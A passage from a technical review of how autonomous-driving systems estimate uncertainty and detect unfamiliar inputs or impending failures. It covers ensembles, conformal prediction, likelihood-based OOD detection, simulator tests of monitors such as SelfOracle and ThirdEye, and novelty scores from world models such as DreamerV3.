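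A second later the car appears at 4 metres. The error is 6 metres and d² is 36/1.4 = 25.7, far above the 99% threshold of 6.63. Even the closest model in the ensemble was wrong by five of its own standard deviations. But the ensemble's variance is still 1.4, because the formula doesn't use the outcome. A monitor based only on the ensemble would have classified the forecast as confident.

If the models had predicted 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 metres, the variance of the means would have been 18 and the total variance 19, a clear warning before the car moved. When the car then appeared at 4 metres, d² would have been only 1.9, so the prediction-error alarm would not have triggered. A monitor that scales its errors by the ensemble's variance therefore needs a separate alarm for the variance.

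When a forecast consists of probabilities, entropy takes the place of variance. Entropy is the average surprisal that a forecast implies. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the split as

entropy of the averaged forecast = average entropy of the forecasts + mutual information

where the mutual information measures how much the models disagree. If every model gives a left turn and a right turn 50% each, the total is 0.69 and all of it is aleatoric. If half the models are certain of a left turn and half are certain of a right turn, the averaged forecast is still 50–50 and the total is still 0.69, but all of it is epistemic.

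Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. On each pass, the software randomly switches off some of the network's units, and the spread between the passes' outputs serves as the uncertainty estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies both methods to highway traffic, computing a mean position and a covariance for every future time step. The drawback of dropout is that it needs multiple passes. Bogdoll and colleagues describe a workaround that makes one pass per camera frame and combines the results of successive frames, after shifting the older results to account for movement.

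Evidential networks need only one pass. In a common version, the network outputs a predicted value and three further numbers, α, β and ν, from which it calculates

aleatoric variance = β/(α − 1), epistemic variance = β/(ν(α − 1))

With α = 2, β = 1 and ν = 2.5, the result is 1 and 0.4, as in the ensemble above. With α = 2, β = 0.7 and ν = 1, it is 0.7 and 0.7. Both settings assign the same probability to every possible observation, so data cannot distinguish them. The choice between them depends on an extra term in the training objective, which makes the total of 1.4 more trustworthy than the way it is split.

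Conformal prediction works with any predictor and outputs a region instead of a variance. Engineers run the predictor on recordings outside its training data and sort the errors by size. With 99 errors, they use the 90th smallest as the radius of the region. The next error has at least a 90% chance of falling within that radius if the new drive comes from the same distribution as the recordings.

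The guaranteed region can still be large. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, to calibrate a simple predictor that assumes constant speed and heading. The region's radius grows from about 1 metre for predictions half a second ahead to about 27 metres for predictions six seconds ahead. A circle of that size covers every lane and the pavements on most roads, leaving a planner little room to route the car.

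### Four scenes

The following scenes are invented. The OOD detector works on camera images, and the ensemble forecasts movement. The prediction-error monitor uses the chi-squared test, or Residual Information when several futures are possible. The cyclist moves sideways at 1 metre per second, and the expected standard deviation in that direction is 0.3 metres.

| Scene | OOD detection | Ensemble uncertainty | Prediction error |
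|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar-looking cyclist swerves | Silent, because every frame resembles the training data | Low before the swerve, because all the models predict a straight path | Fires about 0.8 seconds into the swerve, when the cyclist is 0.77 metres off the forecast path |
| A parade float rolls along at walking pace | Fires on sight, because the training data contain nothing like it | Low if the models use only position and speed, but possibly high if they also use appearance | Silent, because the float moves as forecast |
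| A car at a familiar junction is equally likely to turn left or right | Silent, because the scene is ordinary | High before the turn, but entirely aleatoric, because all the models give 50–50 | Silent, because either turn was a most likely outcome |
| A strange farm machine, which every model treats as a parked lorry, pulls out | Fires on sight, unless its features resemble those of a lorry | Low throughout, because the models share the mistake | Fires once the machine has moved far enough from its forecast position |

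Flagging the float as novel is correct, but warning that it is dangerous is a false alarm unless the parade has closed the road. Combining signals helps in the case of the farm machine, because the OOD alarm may come many seconds before the machine moves.

Prediction error may be no help if the strange object never moves. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driving system that classifies a pressurized fire hose lying across the lane as debris. The hose stays where the system predicted, so no error appears until the car drives over it.

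### Foreign inputs with high likelihood

Likelihood is known to be unreliable as an OOD score. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, give higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concluded that likelihoods alone cannot identify the training set. Its analysis showed that, for one type of model, the problem would persist whatever the parameter values.

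Part of the explanation is a split that *Resultant* (2024) describes:

average log-likelihood of new data = −(distance from the model's distribution) − (entropy of the new data)

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Data with little variety have low entropy, which can outweigh a large distance. Suppose the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their average log-likelihood is −1.42. Out-of-distribution data with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 average −1.05, so they look more typical than the training data. In a car, such data might come from thick fog or the side of a white lorry filling the camera image.

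Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, reply that the most probable input need not be a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never occur. Their test therefore flags inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simpler images receive higher likelihoods and corrected the score for complexity, which made it competitive with the best detectors of the time. According to *Resultant*, this correction doesn't help when the unfamiliar images are as complex as the familiar ones, and the underlying cause remains unresolved.

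A better-trained generative model isn't necessarily better at detecting foreign inputs. In *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025), partly trained models matched and mostly exceeded fully trained ones. Li and colleagues argue that detection should use the ratio of an input's probability under the foreign distribution to its probability under the familiar one. A generative model supplies only the denominator. Estimating the numerator requires some idea of what the foreign inputs will be like, which engineers lack for rare events on the road.

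### When OOD detection is possible at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that an algorithm trained only on familiar data can't, in general, learn to detect every kind of foreign data when familiar and foreign data overlap. Overlap is common in traffic, since a picture of a cyclist riding straight may come from an uneventful trip or from the moment before a swerve. They also found settings without overlap in which detection can't be learned. They proved that it can be learned in other settings, for example when foreign images clearly differ from familiar ones in content and style, and concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

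Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. If every foreign input is more than some known distance from every familiar one, a detector can accept whatever lies within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. Detection is also possible without such a gap if the two kinds of data don't overlap and the distribution of either is smooth enough.

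Finding a feature space with such a gap is difficult. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the training had not required features that separate dogs from cats. Likewise, a network trained to distinguish cars from lorries may not retain the features that make a farm machine unusual. Detection improves with larger networks and broader training, but slowly. On a hard set of out-of-distribution images, even a classifier trained on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples had an error of more than 5% when it used features from the largest network in the study.

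Engineers could include examples from outside the network's usual data during training. Li and colleagues found that this helps the network detect unfamiliar inputs that resemble those examples, but it lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than ten percentage points. A driving system has to cope with rain and unfamiliar streets, so that loss of accuracy would be a serious drawback, even with better detection.

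### When all the models are wrong together

The members of an ensemble usually train on the same data, so they share its gaps. The five models that missed the car at 4 metres agreed closely with one another. More data of the usual kind can make the problem worse. Li and colleagues point out that epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero as a model sees more familiar data, although unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. In their experiment with three image classes, out-of-distribution detection got worse as the training set grew.

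Researchers also dispute what disagreement among ensemble members measures. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyzes linear models with more parameters than training examples. The data don't constrain some combinations of weights, so training leaves those at their random starting values, and the members differ only in them. Doubling the standard deviation of the starting weights therefore quadruples the ensemble's variance, even with the same data. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) also questions whether this variance matches any established notion of uncertainty.

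The objection matters less for a monitor. In the linear case, the disagreement is still zero where the data determine the answer and positive elsewhere, so it can rank inputs even if its scale is arbitrary. Engineers can use recordings to set the threshold. They can also train the members on different data or give them different sensors, which makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't help with an object that appears in none of the datasets. The remaining safeguard for such an object is the later prediction error.

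Conformal regions have a similar weakness, because their guarantee depends on the calibration data. In the nuScenes experiment, regions calibrated on straight driving contained only 66.9% of turning paths, against a target of 90%. A version that allowed for the shift restored coverage to 90.5%. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes the usual corrections, which give more weight to calibration examples that are likely under the new conditions or, if conditions change gradually, to recent ones. *When Environments Shift* (2026) instead proposes enlarging the regions enough to cover any shift up to a stated size.

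All these corrections need information about the shift. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports average coverage of 90.9% for pedestrians in scenes that its predictor had not seen in training, but it used half of each new scene's test data for calibration. A car entering an unfamiliar scene has no such data. A shift can also make uncertainty estimates too cautious. When the same paper calibrated on slow vehicles and tested on fast ones, coverage rose from 89.7% to 99.8%, because fast vehicles mostly drive straight.

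### Scenes that are merely random

Prediction errors have the opposite problem from ensembles, because they can stay high even when the model's probabilities are correct. If children are playing football beside the road and the ball is equally likely to go in any of ten directions at each moment, a perfect model has a surprisal of 2.30 nats whichever way it goes. A monitor with a threshold of 2 would therefore raise the alarm constantly.

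The remedy is to subtract the forecast's entropy, which is its expected surprisal. Here the surprisal and entropy are both 2.30, so the difference is zero, and Residual Information is also zero. But both corrections rely on the model's probabilities being right. If the ball always rolled towards the road, a model that gave all ten directions equal probability would still score zero every time. Only comparing many forecasts with their outcomes would expose the mistake.

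A raw prediction error may be a poor indicator of unfamiliar conditions. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) splits a vehicle's recent path in two so that the error can be computed without waiting for the future. A network predicts the second half from the first, and its loss is the surprisal of what the vehicle actually did. On the Shifts dataset, where the unfamiliar recordings come from new cities or bad weather, this loss detected them with an AUROC of 51%, almost the same as guessing. Drivers in a new city may be about as predictable as drivers in a familiar one. The test measured only whether the loss could identify recordings from unfamiliar conditions, so large errors could still be useful warnings of danger.

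De Vita and colleagues derived a better score from the same forecast by calculating how strongly the loss would change if the network's last internal representation changed slightly. Using the size of this gradient as the alarm signal raised the AUROC to 71%. On a second dataset, Argoverse, they removed turns or fast driving from the training data and then detected them with an AUROC of 70% to 79%. But these unfamiliar manoeuvres often produced smaller gradients than familiar ones, so a monitor that flagged only larger gradients would have missed them. Engineers can't know in advance whether an unforeseen event will raise or lower the score.

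### How well current detectors perform

The best results come from detectors that mark unusual objects pixel by pixel. A standard measure is FPR95, the share of ordinary pixels that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous ones. On the public benchmark SMIYC, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 2.89% for large, varied anomalies, and *OoDDINO* (2025) reports 7.8% for such anomalies and 0.06% for obstacles on the road.

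These benchmarks are small. According to *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025), the SMIYC anomaly track has 110 images and RoadAnomaly, another common benchmark, has 60. A camera recording ten frames a second takes 110 images in 11 seconds, so neither benchmark can show whether false alarms are rare enough for daily driving. Anomalies are also so rare that even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. In the lidar data used by *ReinSeg* (2026), only 87,499 of about 194 million points belong to anomalies. A detector that found 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary points would flag about 23 ordinary points for every anomalous one.

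Semantic anomalies are much harder to detect. On simulated street scenes, the best detector from Ronecker and colleagues found 44% of anomalous frames and wrongly flagged 17% of normal ones. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, found 33% with a false-alarm rate of 3%. When the anomaly was a stop sign on a billboard, the detection rates fell to 17% for the detector and 12% for GPT-4o. The detector based on image patches reacted mainly to visual novelty. In one scene it flagged an unusual pickup truck but not the traffic lights the truck was carrying.

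For trajectory prediction, De Vita and colleagues reached 71% on Shifts, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method in their comparison. Ensembles of five models scored between 51% and 52%, no better than single models, so ensemble disagreement gave almost no indication that a recording came from a new city or from bad weather.

VLMs can be fast enough, but they raise too many false alarms. Runwal and colleagues cut the time per check from about 25 seconds to half a second on a powerful graphics card. On short clips from a British hazard-perception test, their VLM detected 51 of 66 hazards but also flagged 84 of 180 ordinary windows. At one check a second, that would mean 28 false alarms a minute. A more heavily compressed version detected only 7 of the hazards. The team aimed for 80% precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and 90% recall (the share of hazards detected). They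 count the precision target as met at 82.8%, but that figure comes from still images of road surfaces, 79% of which showed damage. Precision on video was 37.8%.

One reason may be that VLMs are strong at detecting static objects but weak at understanding vehicle dynamics and the order of events, as Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz found in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026).

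Adejumo and colleagues use a VLM in two steps. The VLM first receives the scene without its ending and decides whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. It then compares this decision with what the car did. A mismatch resembles a prediction error, but the expectation is about what the car should do rather than what it will do. On 235 computer-generated clips, this method detected 77% of wrong actions with a false-alarm rate of 12%. The same model detected 54% with a false-alarm rate of 7% when it judged the whole video in one step.

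The overall figure combines two kinds of mistake that the monitor caught at very different rates. In a variant where people had marked the moment of decision, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a stop sign on a billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. That variant took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 650 metres.

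## Simulator tests of monitors for driving networks

Most of the detectors described so far ran on recordings, where the software's output could not affect what happened next. In a closed-loop simulator, the driving network steers the car, so a small mistake can grow until the car leaves the road. Researchers can change the weather or damage the network and collect hundreds of failures without hurting anyone. The monitor has to raise an alarm before the car crashes, which is closer to what a passenger needs than detecting an unfamiliar image.

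### SelfOracle

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) tested a monitor named SelfOracle in Udacity's driving simulator. Three networks, including NVIDIA's DAVE-2, learned to turn camera images into steering angles by imitating a human driver in sunny weather. They then steered a car around closed tracks at up to 30 mph (48 km/h).

The main version of SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then re-creates it. The autoencoder was trained on images from sunny laps, so it re-creates sunny images fairly well and dark or foggy ones badly. SelfOracle's score is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and re-created images, which is a reconstruction error, not a prediction error.

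To set the threshold, Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors from normal driving. In their example, the curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392 = 0.038. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.065, the value that only 1% of errors in the fitted distribution exceed.

SelfOracle also averages the errors from the last few frames, so that one odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm. Suppose it averages five frames and the error is normally 0.04. A single error of 0.10 raises the average only to 0.052, which is below the threshold. If the error stays at 0.10, the average crosses the threshold at the third frame, about 0.3 seconds after the change.

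The researchers then added rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle, alone or in combination, and let each condition grow and fade over 60 seconds. They scored the alarms afterwards on the recorded images. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the failure.

With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, SelfOracle detected 405 of 526 failures, or 77%. It raised false alarms in 4.6% of windows in normal conditions and in 11.9% in changed ones. The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1%, which doesn't match the results for this setting. A rate of 4.6% means about 55 false alarms in an hour of sunny driving. In changed conditions, false alarms outnumbered correct ones by 1,027 to 405. The stricter 1% setting reduced false alarms in sunshine to about two an hour, but detection fell to 56%.

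The paper also reports that predictions remained useful up to six seconds before a failure. Stocco and Calzana themselves advise caution about this figure. The bad weather built up gradually and was present for much of each lap, so an early alarm may have been a reaction to the fog rather than to anything that would cause the crash six seconds later.

One variant of SelfOracle used a prediction error. It predicted each image from the preceding ones, about a tenth of a second ahead, and compared the prediction with the real image. Its AUROC was 0.915, almost the same as the autoencoder's 0.924, yet it detected only 9.8% of failures. This was probably because the threshold was too high. It was meant to allow 5% false alarms in sunshine but produced almost none, so a lower threshold would have caught more failures. These results are mildly encouraging for prediction errors, but a network trained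 only on sunny images will also predict foggy ones badly, so the errors may have come from the unfamiliar weather and not from unexpected events.

### Monitors that look inside the network

SelfOracle receives the same images as the driving network but no information about how the network uses them. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) instead uses attention maps, which show how strongly a small change in each pixel would change the steering angle. In normal driving the attention falls mainly on the edges of the lane, but shortly before a failure more of it falls on the background. One of the two best versions of ThirdEye measures how the map changes from frame to frame and takes the highest value in each second. Like SelfOracle, it sets its threshold with a gamma distribution.

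The researchers tested both monitors on three sets of laps with DAVE-2. The first contained the heavy weather and darkness from the SelfOracle experiment. The second had milder rain, fog and snow, in steps from 10% to 100% intensity. The third had sunny weather but used "mutants", versions of DAVE-2 with deliberate training faults such as wrongly labelled data.

The mutants are a useful test because the images look ordinary until the car makes a mistake. In one example, a mutant missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score rose above its threshold a few seconds earlier, but SelfOracle's did so only after the car had left the track.

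Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, reused these recordings to test dropout and ensembles. They used the variance of the proposed steering angles as the alarm score.

Both studies report recall and precision, and combine them in a score called F3:

F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

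F3 favours recall because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. It penalises false alarms very lightly, so a monitor that detects every failure scores 81% even if seven in ten of its alarms are false. The table gives averages over the three sets of laps and over warnings one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Monitor | 2022 study: recall / precision / F3 | 2024 study: recall / precision / F3 |
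|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 86% / 31% / 57% | 79% / 60% / 75% |
| ThirdEye | 99% / 44% / 85% | 88% / 24% / 66% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | not tested | 92% / 37% / 76% |
| Ensemble of 5 | not tested | 94% / 78% / 90% |
| Ensemble of 50 | not tested | 94% / 96% / 94% |

The first SelfOracle experiment doesn't fit in the table, because it used three driving networks and required alarms more than four seconds ahead.

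### Why the ranking changed

ThirdEye clearly beat SelfOracle in 2022 but lost to it in 2024, on largely the same recordings. Part of the 2022 lead seems to come from an error in a reported score. For heavy weather, the 2022 paper lists an F3 of 33% for SelfOracle, but the listed precision of 23% and recall of 87% give about 68%. Correcting that score raises SelfOracle's average from 57% to about 69%, still well below ThirdEye's 85%.

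The rest of the reversal probably comes from the scoring. Grewal and colleagues changed the length of the detection windows and reported each monitor at its best threshold. For SelfOracle, that meant a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% instead of the 5% used in 2022. Engineers preparing a car for unforeseen failures couldn't choose the threshold this way, because they wouldn't yet have examples of those failures to test it on.

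ThirdEye outscored SelfOracle on the mutants in both studies, by 96% to 69% in 2022 and 84% to 57% in 2024. This supports the idea that a monitor that looks only at images has trouble detecting faults in the network itself. But Grewal and colleagues found ThirdEye 105 times slower than ensembles.

The ensembles' lead is large on average, but only the ensemble of 50 beat both SelfOracle and ThirdEye on all three sets of laps. In heavy weather, SelfOracle had an F3 of 92%, against 87% for the ensemble of 5. Ensembles also may not do as well in a car. Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for their ensembles and kept only those that could drive several laps without a mistake. But the recordings came from the earlier study, so on the mutant laps the ensembles were apparently run on images from a car steered by another, faulty network. Their disagreement may have shown that the car was in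 an unusual position on the road, which is useful to know but isn't a measure of the faulty network's own uncertainty.

The evidence on false alarms is also limited. Both studies recorded only three laps in normal conditions, one for each set, to fit the thresholds, and appear to have counted false alarms on the same laps. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024), which instead forecasts the car's distance from the lane centre, divided 31 laps from this collection into 175 episodes averaging 17.5 seconds. A lap therefore takes a little over a minute and a half, and three laps take five or six minutes. A monitor that raised no false alarms in that time could still have a true rate of 30 false alarms an hour.

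Ensembles also did much worse in the tests by De Vita and colleagues, where those made of trajectory predictors were barely better than chance at recognising new cities or bad weather. The steering networks received camera images, which snow changes completely, whereas a trajectory looks much the same in any weather. Ensembles may therefore detect changes in the pixels well but changes in behaviour poorly.

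### End-to-end planners in CARLA

More recent tests use larger networks that plan a path through traffic. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran three such planners (DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD) on 220 routes in CARLA, an open-source simulator with towns and other road users. They counted collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route as failures.

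Their monitor is a small probe that reads the planner's internal representations of other road users, the car itself and the map. It gives each element a risk score and combines the scores so that a few high ones can dominate. Unlike SelfOracle, it learned from labelled failures, for which they marked every frame in the last two seconds before a failure as dangerous.

Liang and colleagues compared the probe with a simpler monitor that measures how much the car's recent plans and commands have changed. If the plan half a second ago was to go straight and the current plan is to swerve, the score rises. This is the closest thing to a prediction error in the study, although it compares two plans rather than a plan with its outcome. The table shows the results with thresholds that allow false alarms in 5% of frames. A missed failure counts as a warning time of zero.

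| Planner | Probe: failures detected | Probe: average warning | Plan changes: failures detected | Plan changes: average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 49.7% | 0.70 s | 50.5% | 0.63 s |
| UniAD | 72.5% | 1.12 s | 57.3% | 0.77 s |
| VAD | 71.3% | 1.23 s | 72.3% | 1.16 s |

The probe was better at ranking individual frames, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87 against 0.72 to 0.81. But on two of the three planners, the simple check of plan changes warned of slightly more failures, even though it wasn't trained on any. For DriveTransformer, the probe's successful warnings came an average of 1.4 seconds before the failure. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 20 metres in that time and needs about 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², so it would have just enough room if it braked at once.

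A false-alarm rate of 5% is still far too high, because at the simulator's 20 frames a second, the monitor would wrongly flag one frame every second on average.

The comparison didn't include SelfOracle, ThirdEye or ensembles, so it neither confirms nor overturns the Udacity ranking. Ensembles would be harder to use with these planners because each planner takes much more computation than the small steering networks in the Udacity test. The probe takes 6.5 milliseconds per step, which is 2.67% of DriveTransformer's running time, so the planner takes about 240 milliseconds on a data-centre processor. An ensemble of five copies would need five times the computing power. The five Udacity steering networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image in total.

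It is also unclear whether a monitor needs access to a planner's internal features. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained monitors to predict when VAD's planned path would have a large average error. A monitor that read VAD's internal features reached an AUROC of 0.868, while one that used only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path reached 0.924. These monitors predicted bad trajectories rather than crashes, so the figures aren't comparable with those from CARLA. Still, they suggest that Liang and colleagues' probe may have outperformed other monitors partly because it was trained on failures and the others weren't. Their own results also suggest this, since a probe that read only DriveTransformer's representation of its own motion and plan did almost as well as the full one.

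Monitors that learn from failures can also give longer warnings. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, trained a monitor on recorded disengagements, moments when a driving system had to hand over to a human. The monitor combined camera images, planned paths and the car's motion, and predicted more than 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of just under 15%. This approach needs recorded failures to train on, so engineers can't rely on it for unknown hazardous scenarios.

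A warning also has to lead to a better action than continuing as planned. *Centaur* (2025) tested this with an end-to-end planner, and its best uncertainty score flagged 62.8% of the frames in which the planner would fail. Yet switching to a fallback when uncertainty was high lowered the overall driving score with every uncertainty measure tested. A likely reason is that false alarms replaced good plans with worse ones. The three Udacity studies couldn't have found this effect because they scored alarms on recorded runs, where the alarms could not affect the driving.

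### From the simulator to the road

Simulated weather probably makes the monitors look better than they are. Heavy fog changes nearly every pixel, and the networks had trained only in sunshine. A company that sells self-driving cars would include rain and fog in the training data, leaving rarer and less visible problems for the monitor to find. In the 2024 study, the share of failures that SelfOracle detected fell from 95% in heavy weather to 84% in milder weather and 57% with the mutants. When the mutant failures were still three seconds away, it detected 41%.

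The roads were also very simple. The Udacity car only had to stay on a closed track, so it usually failed by drifting off the road. Grewal and colleagues treat three seconds as enough time to prevent a failure at 30 mph. On a real street, a child can run out from behind a parked van less than three seconds before a collision, and no monitor can give three seconds of warning if there was nothing to detect earlier.

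Another difficulty is that the researchers fitted the thresholds in the same simulator they used for testing. Liang and colleagues kept the thresholds fixed and tested them on two new sets of routes in CARLA. False-alarm rates ranged from 2.7% to 6.4%, and the probe still detected 50% to 72% of failures. The thresholds carried over reasonably well to the new routes, but every image came from CARLA.

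Even small technical differences can affect the results. Grewal and colleagues changed the detection windows because different computers had recorded the Udacity laps at different frame rates, and they report that this altered the scores of both SelfOracle and ThirdEye. Moving from rendered images to a real camera, with its glare, dirt and noise, is a much bigger change.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the gap between simulation and reality for driving itself. They built a simulated copy of a small physical car and its indoor tracks, then ran matching tests of an end-to-end network and a modular system in four ways: entirely in simulation, with the real car moving but receiving simulated sensor data, with virtual objects inserted into real sensor data, and entirely in the real world.

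Pure simulation underestimated how much the real car's behaviour varied. Some failures didn't carry over from one kind of test to another, and differences in what the sensors recorded mattered more than differences in how the car responded to commands. The experiment didn't include monitors, but the sensor differences are a problem for those that depend on camera images. SelfOracle's threshold, for example, is based entirely on pixel errors from rendered sunny laps, so engineers would at least have to refit it on real images.

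The tests with virtual objects in real sensor data came closest to the real world and were the only ones that reproduced the real system's failures. Researchers could test monitors the same way, since a virtual pedestrian can step in front of a real car without anyone being hurt. The monitor's input would contain real camera noise, but the researchers would still control when the danger appeared.

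## Experiments with world models

Most of the driving networks in the Udacity and CARLA tests did not predict their next observations, so researchers had to add an external monitor. A system with a world model already makes this prediction, so a monitor can reuse it. Researchers have tested this mainly in video games and on simulated robots, with a few experiments in CARLA and very few on real machines.

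### Two beliefs about one moment

DreamerV3, a widely used world model, keeps a memory h of past observations and actions. At each step it forms two beliefs about the current state of the scene, z. The first, called the prior, uses only the memory. The second, called the posterior, also uses the new observation x. Each belief is a set of probabilities over compressed codes, not over pixels. The novelty score is the gap between them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

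novelty score = KL( belief after x ‖ belief before x )

This score is Bayesian surprise applied to the model's internal state. Suppose that state had only two values, "lead car keeps its speed" and "lead car brakes". If their prior probabilities are 98% and 2%, and their posterior probabilities are 5% and 95%, the score is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.02) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.98) = 3.52. If the new image leaves the probabilities unchanged, the score is zero.

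The score takes little extra computation because the system already needs the posterior to choose its next action. It only has to compute the prior with a small network and compare the two, without generating a predicted image. Training reduces the gap between the prior and the posterior, so the score is small on familiar data. DreamerV3 stops reducing this gap below 1 nat, so differences under that level probably mean little.

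The score has the same weakness at junctions as Bayesian surprise. When two turns are equally likely, it rises to 0.69 whichever one is taken. It also depends on the encoder, the part that turns an image into a code. If the encoder gives a strange farm machine the code for a parked lorry, both beliefs contain a parked lorry, and the gap between them stays small until the machine moves.

### An alarm without a tuned threshold

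Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, built an alarm on this score using DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. Any fixed threshold requires some idea of how large the score will be when something new happens. To avoid this, they compare the score with a limit that the model recalculates at every step. An alarm sounds when

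A > B − C

where A is the novelty score, B is the gap between the posterior and a belief formed with an empty memory and no image, and C is the gap between the posterior and a belief formed from the image alone. B − C therefore measures how much the image helps when the model has no memory.

In an invented example, an ordinary moment has A = 1, B = 20 and C = 8. The limit, B − C, is 12, so no alarm sounds. An unfamiliar image might raise A to 15 and C to 14 while B stays at 20. The limit then falls to 6, and the alarm sounds. If C exceeds B, the limit is negative and the alarm always sounds, because A can't be below zero.

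The researchers trained agents in normal versions of Atari games, a grid world called MiniGrid and simulated robot tasks. They then ran the agents, without retraining, in altered versions for 300 episodes each. One baseline compared the images the world model generated from its prior and posterior. The other, RIQN, used an ensemble of five forecasting networks with a CUSUM. The researchers tuned the thresholds of both baselines for each environment.

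The new method's false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every unaltered environment. RIQN's rate averaged 31% in the Atari games and 28% in the robot tasks. The table shows each method's average delay in steps, followed by its AUROC, for a few of the changes.

| Change | KL limit | Image comparison | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | under 0.01 / at least 0.99 | 2.3 / at least 0.99 | 2.9 / 0.94 |
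| Boxing: one-armed variant | 52.6 / 0.71 | 22.5 / 0.61 | 347.5 / 0.51 |
| Walking robot: higher friction | 5.9 / at least 0.99 | 2.0 / 0.96 | 13.6 / 0.72 |
| Pole on a cart: low damping | 20.2 / 0.78 | 110.8 / 0.40 | 5.3 / 0.54 |
| Four-legged robot: high damping | 112.9 / 0.51 | 52.9 / 0.42 | 103.0 / 0.49 |

The method did best when the change was clearly visible in the image. Results were mixed for changes in the physics, and the method scored no better than guessing when the damping of the four-legged robot's joints changed. RIQN had a short delay on the pole task, but its false-alarm rate there was as high as 68%, which makes the delay less impressive. For a car, comparable physical changes would be worn brakes or an icy road, which a camera may hardly show.

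The method's main attraction is its low false-alarm rate, but "at most 1%" is too loose a bound for driving. Zollicoffer and colleagues also define novelty as a permanent change, excluding one-off events, and tested only permanent changes. Their results therefore don't show how well the score would detect a cyclist who swerves once.

The results also depend on the world model. With a transformer-based model, the delays on three altered versions of Freeway rose from almost nothing to between 3 and 13 steps. The KL method doesn't work with diffusion models that produce images directly, because they lack the internal probability distributions that the method compares.

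In MiniGrid, an agent's habits caused false alarms. The agent learned to walk through a door from left to right, so its world model received few images of the door's other side. When the agent later saw that side, the alarm sounded, even though the door had always been there. Training the agent from both sides of the map raised the accuracy of the alarms from 49% to 91%. A cautious driving system would have similar gaps in its experience, because careful driving keeps it out of situations that it may one day have to handle.

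### Watching a trained controller

Domberg and Schildbach measured the raw prediction error of DreamerV3 while a trained policy controlled a robot. They argue that the error can indicate whether the policy is reliable, because the policy and the world model learned from the same data. If the world model predicts a situation badly, then the policy has probably not learned a good action for it.

When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, a simulated walking figure dropped to its knees, and the prediction error rose with each later fall. In another test, a robot arm fetched a ball and held it at a target. Tripling the gear ratio at the elbow raised the average error from about 0.4 to 1.0, and the largest mismatch was in the elbow's speed, which an engineer could use to locate the fault. The same method exposed flipped coordinate axes and sensor delays when the researchers moved their quadcopter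 controller from simulation to the real machine.

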